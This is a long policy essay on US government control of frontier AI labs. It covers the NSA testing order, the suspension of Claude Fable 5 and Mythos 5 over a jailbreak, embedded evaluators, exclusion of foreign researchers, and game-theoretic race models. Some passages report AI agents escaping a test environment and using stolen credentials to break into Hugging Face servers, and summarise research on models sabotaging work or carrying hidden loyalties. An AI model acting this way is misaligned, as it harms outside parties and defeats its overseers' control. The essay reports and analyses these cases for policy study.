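Mythos made it hard to treat the release of a new model as purely a business decision. The Cairo Review argued that when Anthropic said a model was too dangerous for general use, it accepted the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

Trump postponed the planned May 21 signing of an order on testing such models, saying he disliked parts of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The weaker version he signed on June 2 allowed the government 30 days with a new model before its release, down from 90 in an earlier outline (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*).

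The order directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what score makes one a "covered frontier model". The NSA runs the tests, a role that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described as part of a significant new institutional structure. Companies may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

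It is unclear how voluntary this will remain. AI executives reportedly believe the government already expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Participating companies also have limited means of disputing the result. Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the order does not define the standard for a covered model, and that officials need share their assessments only "as appropriate".

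Industry lobbying cut the period of access by two-thirds in less than two weeks, so the episode does not fit a simple story in which each step leads to a larger one.

The stated reason for the order was the models' capabilities. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) described systems that can find unknown software weaknesses and exploit them with very little human help. Such a model is dangerous in any customer's hands, even if nobody steals it. Theft came up mainly as something the government itself had to prevent. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) quotes a requirement that officials protect the models they receive against "insider-risk" and other dangers. Early access may help the government find problems, but it also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the model.

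The choice of the NSA reflects a security mindset. The Commerce Department already had a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tested models from several labs by agreement. Fear of cyberattacks would have justified testing by either agency. Putting a spy agency in charge and classifying the test makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Shutting out foreign users

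Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, it directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

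The two models were almost the same. Mythos 5 was the underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected users, while Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The government gave no details of its concern in the directive's letter, but Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round those safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

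Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised that nobody could bypass its safeguards, and thought no developer could yet promise this. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no company could release a new one. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence.

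The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, under a separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's order at the beginning of June had ruled out preclearance under its own framework. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026).

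Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Of the three events of 2026, it looks most like what critics of the security framing predicted. The government claimed an emergency, gave few reasons and divided people into Americans and foreigners.

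But a jailbreak doesn't involve stealing weights, and it works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy, so a ban on foreigners was an odd response to one. The most likely explanation is that officials used a power they already had. Export-control law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, while the government had no general power to recall an unsafe model. A law that let it suspend a dangerous model for everyone would have suited the problem better.

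Secret evidence could change this judgment. The Cairo Review said it was possible that officials had learned of Chinese access to Mythos's abilities, but unlikely that this was the main reason. Even if Chinese access was not the main reason, rivalry with China helps to explain why export controls were available and why officials were used to applying them to AI.

### Public stakes in AI companies

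In early June Trump also showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. The government already owned part of Intel, so the idea had a recent precedent. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review read this as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

Some arguments for public ownership have nothing to do with national security. If AI does most work better than people can, wages may fall while the owners of AI companies become extremely rich. A public stake would give everyone a share of the profits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes this danger seriously but prefers other remedies. For a permanent fall in demand for labour, he suggests a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as another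 possibility.

Ownership and control need not go together. The public could hold non-voting shares, which would pay dividends but give officials no say over a lab's research. The Pentagon tried to dictate how its forces could use Claude without owning any of Anthropic. A large stake could also weaken safety regulation, since a government that profits from releases has a reason not to delay them.

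### What fear of theft added

Warnings about stolen weights were probably not a necessary cause of any of the three events. In each, the government was motivated by what models could do. Even if the warnings had never become popular, the Pentagon would still have wanted Claude without restrictions, and Mythos would still have alarmed officials. The directive required only a suspected jailbreak and an existing law.

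The theft argument matters more for measures the government has not yet taken. A fear of jailbreaks justifies testing models, but only the danger of espionage or sabotage does much to justify security clearances for engineers or isolated data centres. If Congress imposes security requirements on labs, or the NSA begins to guard them, the theft argument will have played a much larger part than it did in 2026. The clearest official warning about copying that year, the September advisory on distillation, recommended defences to companies and left them in charge of their models.

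The Cairo Review made a broader criticism that passes this test. It argued that lab leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons are themselves making the case for exceptional state power. It singled out Amodei for combining two separable claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has rejected the nuclear comparison, arguing that people use the company's chips for video games and medical imaging. Huang has an obvious interest in making the chips sound harmless, since Nvidia wants to sell as many as it can.

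If The Cairo Review is right, safety advocates could stop talking about spies and still encourage government control, because any honest warning about a model that can attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon gives officials a reason to intervene. Amodei accepts this and thinks officials should intervene. In his view, the public worries about AI because the risks are real, and better marketing would not remove them. Safety advocates could more easily drop the part of his case about national competition, because an argument for testing dangerous models does not depend on which country is ahead.

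### Is public control desirable?

Someone has to be able to stop a company from releasing a model that could kill large numbers of people. Amodei compares the leading models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He proposes that qualified outside testers examine each of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block any model that failed. The rule would apply to every American lab, so none would lose customers by slowing down alone. The same law would require labs to protect their weights, which would make lab security part of ordinary safety regulation.

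There is also a democratic argument for public control. Hegseth and Trump objected that a private company should not decide how the armed forces fight. Many people who dislike both men would agree. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei writes that companies cannot safely be fully entrusted with AI, and cites the East India Company as a business that acquired some of the powers of a state.

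But Amodei does not think it can be fully entrusted to governments either, and the events of 2026 support him. The same government that might one day require safety tests was trying to remove limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its officials punished a company for criticising them and banned a model without publishing their reasons. AI could also remove an old check on rulers, because soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and a fully automated army of drones might not. Amodei therefore wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, and he wants their use within the country banned.

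Unpredictable controls could drive away foreign customers and defeat their own purpose. A hospital or ministry abroad that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to consider an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. China makes the best of these models, and no official in Washington can switch them off. The Cairo Review warned that sudden restrictions could therefore spread Chinese AI around the world, which is usually the opposite of what supporters of tight controls want.

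Much therefore depends on which part of the government has control and on what terms. A civilian regulator that tests for a short list of dangers and publishes its reasons is very different from a military customer that wants no restrictions. Anthropic asked for such a regulator while fighting such a customer in court, and these positions are consistent. After the June directive, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

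Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favouritism, but they would work only if courts enforced them against a president. The two supply-chain rulings are not encouraging. Both laws limit the Pentagon's power, but the appeals court still found that Hegseth had stayed within his limits. A testing law would be easier to enforce if it named the dangers it covered and required the findings to come from someone the president could not easily dismiss.

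## Secrecy, outside scrutiny and the exclusion of foreign researchers

Courts and legislatures can restrain a company or a government only if somebody outside knows what it is doing with its models. Critics of the security framing expect outsiders to know less as labs defend themselves against spies. Some defences hide information that outsiders need, but others hide almost nothing except the model weights a thief would want.

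### What each measure hides

Limiting who can copy a model's weights does the least harm to outside knowledge. The public never had these weights, and most staff can work without them. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations need more than its answers, but a lab can let them work on its own machines. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to do this with Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. Academics without such an invitation have to study open-weight models, but that would be true even if the lab's security were weak, as long as it kept its weights private.

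Dividing research into need-to-know groups has greater drawbacks, because it withholds information from colleagues. A safety researcher studying why a model deceives people may need to know what its training rewarded, which is the kind of information a lab most wants to hide from rivals. Fewer employees also know enough to recognise a danger and warn others, as at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. A lab could give a few safety researchers access to every group's work, but each would then be a more valuable target for a spy.

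Vetting staff affects who can learn facts about a lab's work and how freely they speak, even though it conceals nothing by itself. Arnold would add continuous security training and insider-threat awareness programmes to federal clearances for anyone working on high-risk models. An engineer who cannot work without a clearance has more to lose by complaining. Vetting harms safety research if it keeps out good researchers or frightens them into silence, but does much less harm if it covers only things like criminal records and undisclosed second jobs.

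When a government classifies its test results, as it may under the June 2026 executive order, independent researchers cannot repeat the test, and voters cannot tell whether officials ignored a bad result. Officials have good reasons to keep the questions secret, because a detailed test of how to break into a computer network is partly a set of instructions, and a developer could train a model on published questions. But they could still publish the score and what they decided to do about it.

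A lab hides the most from outsiders when it keeps its strongest models internal. Customers, academics and journalists cannot test these models, and legislators may not know they exist. The lab gains some protection because competitors cannot query the models to distil them. Its own safety team may also gain time to study them, but independent researchers have to wait for a release or an invitation.

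### Strong models behind closed doors

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, argues that a long wait for outside scrutiny could be dangerous. A company using its best models to automate its own research could advance very quickly with little outward sign. A model with goals of its own might sabotage that research before any outsider had examined the model, and the company might gain enormous power before a government noticed.

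In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were more worried about people. If AI could replace soldiers, officials and hackers, a small group with exclusive access to the best models could seize power with far fewer willing helpers. The group could also build a hidden loyalty into models that an army or ministry later adopted. Secrecy makes both easier, because the employees most likely to object would not know what was happening.

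No one has seized power this way, but a serious failure has already occurred during development. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that checking only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Apollo adds that the danger depends partly on things no test of a model can measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

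When AI progress speeds up, the same delay before release leaves a larger gap between a company's private models and the public ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, a model that Anthropic used privately for six months before release would now be about as far ahead of public models as one held back for a year would have been during that earlier period.

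The security framing is only one cause of this secrecy. Companies also hide their research from competitors in the same city, and would continue to do so if nobody mentioned China. Some security measures also make a coup harder. A conspirator who wants to give a model a hidden loyalty has to alter it without colleagues noticing. Strict controls on who may change the weights, and a record of every change, would help prevent this.

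A lab can keep its weights secure while disclosing that it has a stronger internal model, what the model can do and what staff use it for. Disclosure does have a drawback, because rivals who learn that something is possible may try harder to achieve it, though they would still have to work out how.

### Independent evaluators inside the labs

A company can combine secrecy with scrutiny by bringing in outsiders and letting them publish their conclusions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that evaluators working inside a company can see more than they could from outside, under stronger security controls. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements that autumn.

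Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions.

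The estimate that the pace of progress had doubled came from METR's first report under the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They took no payment. They would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as three times.

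Readers can do little to check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

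Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a British House of Commons committee's request for the full report, calling the material highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work "hard for others to verify". Anthropic did not mention spies or China in either explanation. The redactions would protect research secrets from a foreign state, but they could equally protect Anthropic from competitors such as OpenAI.

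How much companies withhold from an assessment seems to depend heavily on its subject. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk of misbehaving AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A study of why research is speeding up is much more likely to touch on research secrets than a study of whether agents disobey instructions. If this pattern holds, companies can be fairly open about many safety failures while guarding their methods closely.

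Confidential access can still correct what a company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

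OpenAI chose four groups of evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The terms for Apollo appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the conditions its staff accepted.

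| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first report | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |
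| Another limit | Some redactions are hard to describe | What staff tell them needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | They may publish no results about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because these are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will see at least one of them and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning, but voters and legislators would not know it had received one.

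OpenAI also has considerable power over who the evaluators are and what they can examine. The Transluce staff need its approval, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can report any refusal. Some screening is necessary because an evaluator could be a spy, but a company could also use this power to keep out critics.

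In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a narrower programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. This will probably deter employees who have something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

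Employees have another reason to be careful. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were careless with secrets or whether OpenAI used its secrecy rules against people helping its inspectors.

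These arrangements are better at finding failures than at limiting a company's power. The companies invited the evaluators, and no law requires them to do so again. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising alarms. Anthropic's refusal to the British committee suggests that someone outside the company who has the power to act should also receive the full report. A regulator could hold it in confidence, as regulators already do with other trade secrets.

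### Exclusion by nationality

A lab or government can also try to protect secrets by excluding people from a particular country. The best evidence about the effects comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding rather than for theft.

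*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

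Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer, so the true percentages could be lower. The survey also followed two years of the pandemic, when hostility towards Asian Americans was common, and there was no equivalent survey from before 2018. The same researchers used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists worked, and found a steady rise in the number returning to China. That rise began before the Initiative, so the Initiative cannot explain all of it.

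*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a better comparison. It studied more than 113,000 scientists as the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Both groups lived through the pandemic, so it is less likely to be the sole explanation, though it may have disrupted work with China in particular.

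The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. Few of the scientists in either study worked on advanced AI, and universities have fewer trade secrets to protect than AI labs do. But AI labs depend heavily on the same group of people. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A rule like the directive of June 2026, which cut off even Anthropic's own foreign staff from two models, could therefore deprive an American lab of many of the people who make its models safe.

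In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on customers in China to companies anywhere whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region. The new rule depends on a company's ownership rather than its employees' citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at an American company could still use Claude. The rule stops Chinese companies from getting around the ban through foreign subsidiaries, but it also prevents safety researchers at those subsidiaries, whatever their citizenship, from testing Claude.

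In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, cited the rule to senators as evidence that AI companies should "put America's national security first". Chhabra also said that the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals. Some of those people may pay more attention to the first message. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that disagreement with the company's statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation", was 40% of the reason for leaving. This is only one departure, but it shows that a company's language can help drive away a researcher whom its access rules did not affect.

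### Vetting people without sorting them by passport

Linwei Ding's thefts from Google show that insiders are a real danger. Supporters of excluding foreign researchers can also point out that Ding was a Chinese citizen and that Beijing can pressure people whose families live in China. A lab would be careless to ignore foreign ties altogether.

Citizenship is still a poor way to find the few people who steal. Suppose a lab employs 400 Chinese citizens and two of them are thieves. Dismissing them all would remove 398 honest employees, and would do nothing to prevent theft by an American in debt or a British scientist with political sympathies like Alan Nunn May's. A lab can watch all employees for the signs present in Ding's case, which were bulk copying of confidential files and undisclosed dealings with other companies. It can also ask everyone about obligations to any foreign government,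 and judge each answer individually.

Some proposals would reintroduce nationality as a criterion without mentioning it. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so Arnold's plan to require clearances for high-risk models would exclude most foreign researchers unless Congress made exceptions. Companies can avoid this by doing their own vetting, but if the government takes over the vetting, labs will lose their foreign researchers unless it creates a separate procedure for them.

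### The American policy of 1985

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was strengthening its armed forces with American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson found in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for little of it. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

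- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other friendly sources protected it equally well.

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, and it remains the basic American policy. It says that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from industrial development and production. If national security requires controls on the results of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify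 them, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. This reverses the 1946 presumption for "restricted data", under which atomic information was secret until officials released it.

The directive does not cover research that AI companies fund themselves, but the panel's conditions are still useful for deciding what to protect. Model weights are a finished industrial product, so a lab can guard them without restricting fundamental research. A method for detecting deception in a model would usually fail the third condition, because it gives a rival little military benefit. The recipe for training a leading model may meet the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth if Chinese labs have already worked it out themselves, as they have with many methods.

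The hardest cases are discoveries that make a model both safer and more capable, since publishing them helps careful developers and rivals. The 1985 policy required a public agency to make decisions about restricting publication, usually before the research began. Anthropic and OpenAI make these decisions privately, after reading what their evaluators want to publish.

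## Whether better protection of weights speeds up or slows down the US–China race

The secrecy that comes with guarding AI labs would be much easier to justify if it led the United States and China to develop AI more carefully than if it made them race. Either outcome is plausible, because preventing theft preserves both the leader's reward for hurrying and the time it has to be careful.

### An invented example

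Suppose two countries are competing to build a very powerful AI system. Each values winning at 100, losing at 0, and ending up level at 50. These numbers are made up. If the loser steals the winner's weights, the two countries end up level.

Let p be the chance of such a theft. The winner can expect 100 × (1 − p) + 50 × p, and the loser can expect 50 × p. The gap between winning and losing is therefore 100 × (1 − p).

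| | Weak security (p = 0.8) | Strong security (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of winning | 60 | 95 |
| Expected value of losing | 40 | 5 |
| Gap between them | 20 | 90 |
| Expected usable part of a 12-month lead | 2.4 months | 10.8 months |

With weak security, a country loses little by coming second, because it will probably get the winner's model anyway. Suppose winning is worth 20 units more than coming second when security is weak, and 90 units more when it is strong. If racing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the expected gain is 6 units with weak security and 27 with strong security. If the spending and added danger amount to a loss of 15 units, racing is worthwhile only when security is strong.

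One country's security affects both countries' incentives. If the United States cuts its risk of theft to 0.1 while China's stays at 0.8, the gap between winning and coming second rises from 20 to 55 for both countries. This is because the United States can keep what it builds if it wins, and China can no longer count on stealing if it comes second.

But if a theft would wipe out the leader's lead at once, strong security also gives the leader 8.4 more months that it could spend on testing and safety research. Whether the world ends up safer depends on how the leader uses those months. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster starts at 20%, the extra racing adds 5 percentage points, and each month the leader spends on safety removes one point.

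| Share of the lead spent on safety | Chance of disaster, weak security | Chance of disaster, strong security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| Half | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| All | 17.6% | 14.2% |

With these numbers, strong security makes a disaster less likely only if the leader spends at least 60% of its lead on safety. Different numbers would give a different threshold, and if security caused no extra racing, there would be no threshold.

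The example probably understates the danger of theft in one respect, because it stops at parity, and two countries with the same model would go on competing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a scenario in which a leak of weights to a foreign power starts a rush to copy and scale up the system. A theft can therefore speed up the race even if the prospect of theft had made racing less attractive.

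### What a lead is worth in formal models

The best-known model of an AI race somewhat supports the case for guarding a lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined teams that each have a fixed capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

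A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake it, the second-place team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has the same expected value. If the leader were any more careful, the second-place team would gain by overtaking it.

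A theft that brought the two teams level would cut both the lead and the leader's safety to zero. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument in mathematical form. But critics of that argument dispute the model's assumption that the leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin and so uses all the advantage it can spare to improve safety. A government that wanted military supremacy might prefer to keep the wide margin.

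Enmity matters as much as the lead in this formula. Suppose that guarding the weights doubles a lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but the speeches justifying this double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.5. If a lab protected its weights without talk of an enemy, it would benefit from the longer lead and avoid the increase in enmity.

A lead may also be dangerous because it can push the country behind to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. But a capable and bitterly hostile laggard cuts corners to get ahead, and the danger to everyone falls if it catches up. If China is that kind of rival, security that keeps it slightly behind could be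 more dangerous than parity.

There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

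The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. The result is consistent with the idea of a desperate laggard but is only weak evidence for it.

A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models whether a leader would pause. Two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger grows as the more advanced firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low enough, both firms race forever. If it is high enough, a firm with a lead advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety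 research or its competitor to catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself.

In this model, a leader uses its lead to be cautious, for selfish reasons, if it faces enough danger and cares enough about the future. A government that thinks the danger is small would behave like the firms that race forever, and protecting the weights does not change that belief.

### What rivals know about each other

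Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Their formulas can be applied to two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and to about 42% if each knows both. A team has a reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak or that its rival is close.

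This apparent support for secrecy is sensitive to the model's assumptions. When enmity is lower and capability counts for less, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced the assumption that the higher score always wins with one that lets the weaker side win by luck. They found that open knowledge was then less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small advantage in performance almost decides the winner. States that discover a large gap between them compete less, and this usually outweighs the added risk from states that discover they are close and cut corners.

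The answer depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide a war, the exception applies and openness could make things worse. If AI strengthens a country gradually, as most technologies have, openness should help.

None of this shows whether two countries that wanted to stop could do so. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, each of two firms would like to stop once the danger is high enough, if the other stops too.

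If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. But finding out faster does not always help when the firms only partly trust each other. A firm that can check quickly has a reason to wait for its rival to stop first, and both may keep waiting. In a later model by the same researchers, hiding internal capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

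Encrypting weights or limiting who can copy them barely affects these results, because a rival can still learn how capable the model is. Keeping the strongest models private and forbidding staff to talk about them affects the results a great deal. But strict protection of weights does hide some information about a model's capabilities, because a spy who stole the model could measure exactly what it does.

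### Deterrence that depends on spying

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that fear of sabotage could restrain a race even if promises would not. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that seemed close to an overwhelming lead would expect its rivals to disable its project. Rivals might corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. No country would attempt such a project, because none could expect to finish it undisturbed.

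For this to work, countries have to see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and colleagues would like countries to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility is creating a destabilising model. Until then, countries rely on espionage, much of which depends on poor lab security. Hendrycks and colleagues write that to spy on most AI companies, a spy would need only a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

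They therefore recommend security that can stop terrorists and employees who want to release a model on principle, but not security meant to stop a superpower. They think trying to stop a superpower would take years, fail anyway and make sabotage more likely. It would also drive out many of the Chinese citizens who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think the protection that RAND calls SL5 would be destabilising, because a rival that could not spy on a project or disrupt it with a cyberattack would have to guess how far along it was, and would have few options less drastic than a missile strike.

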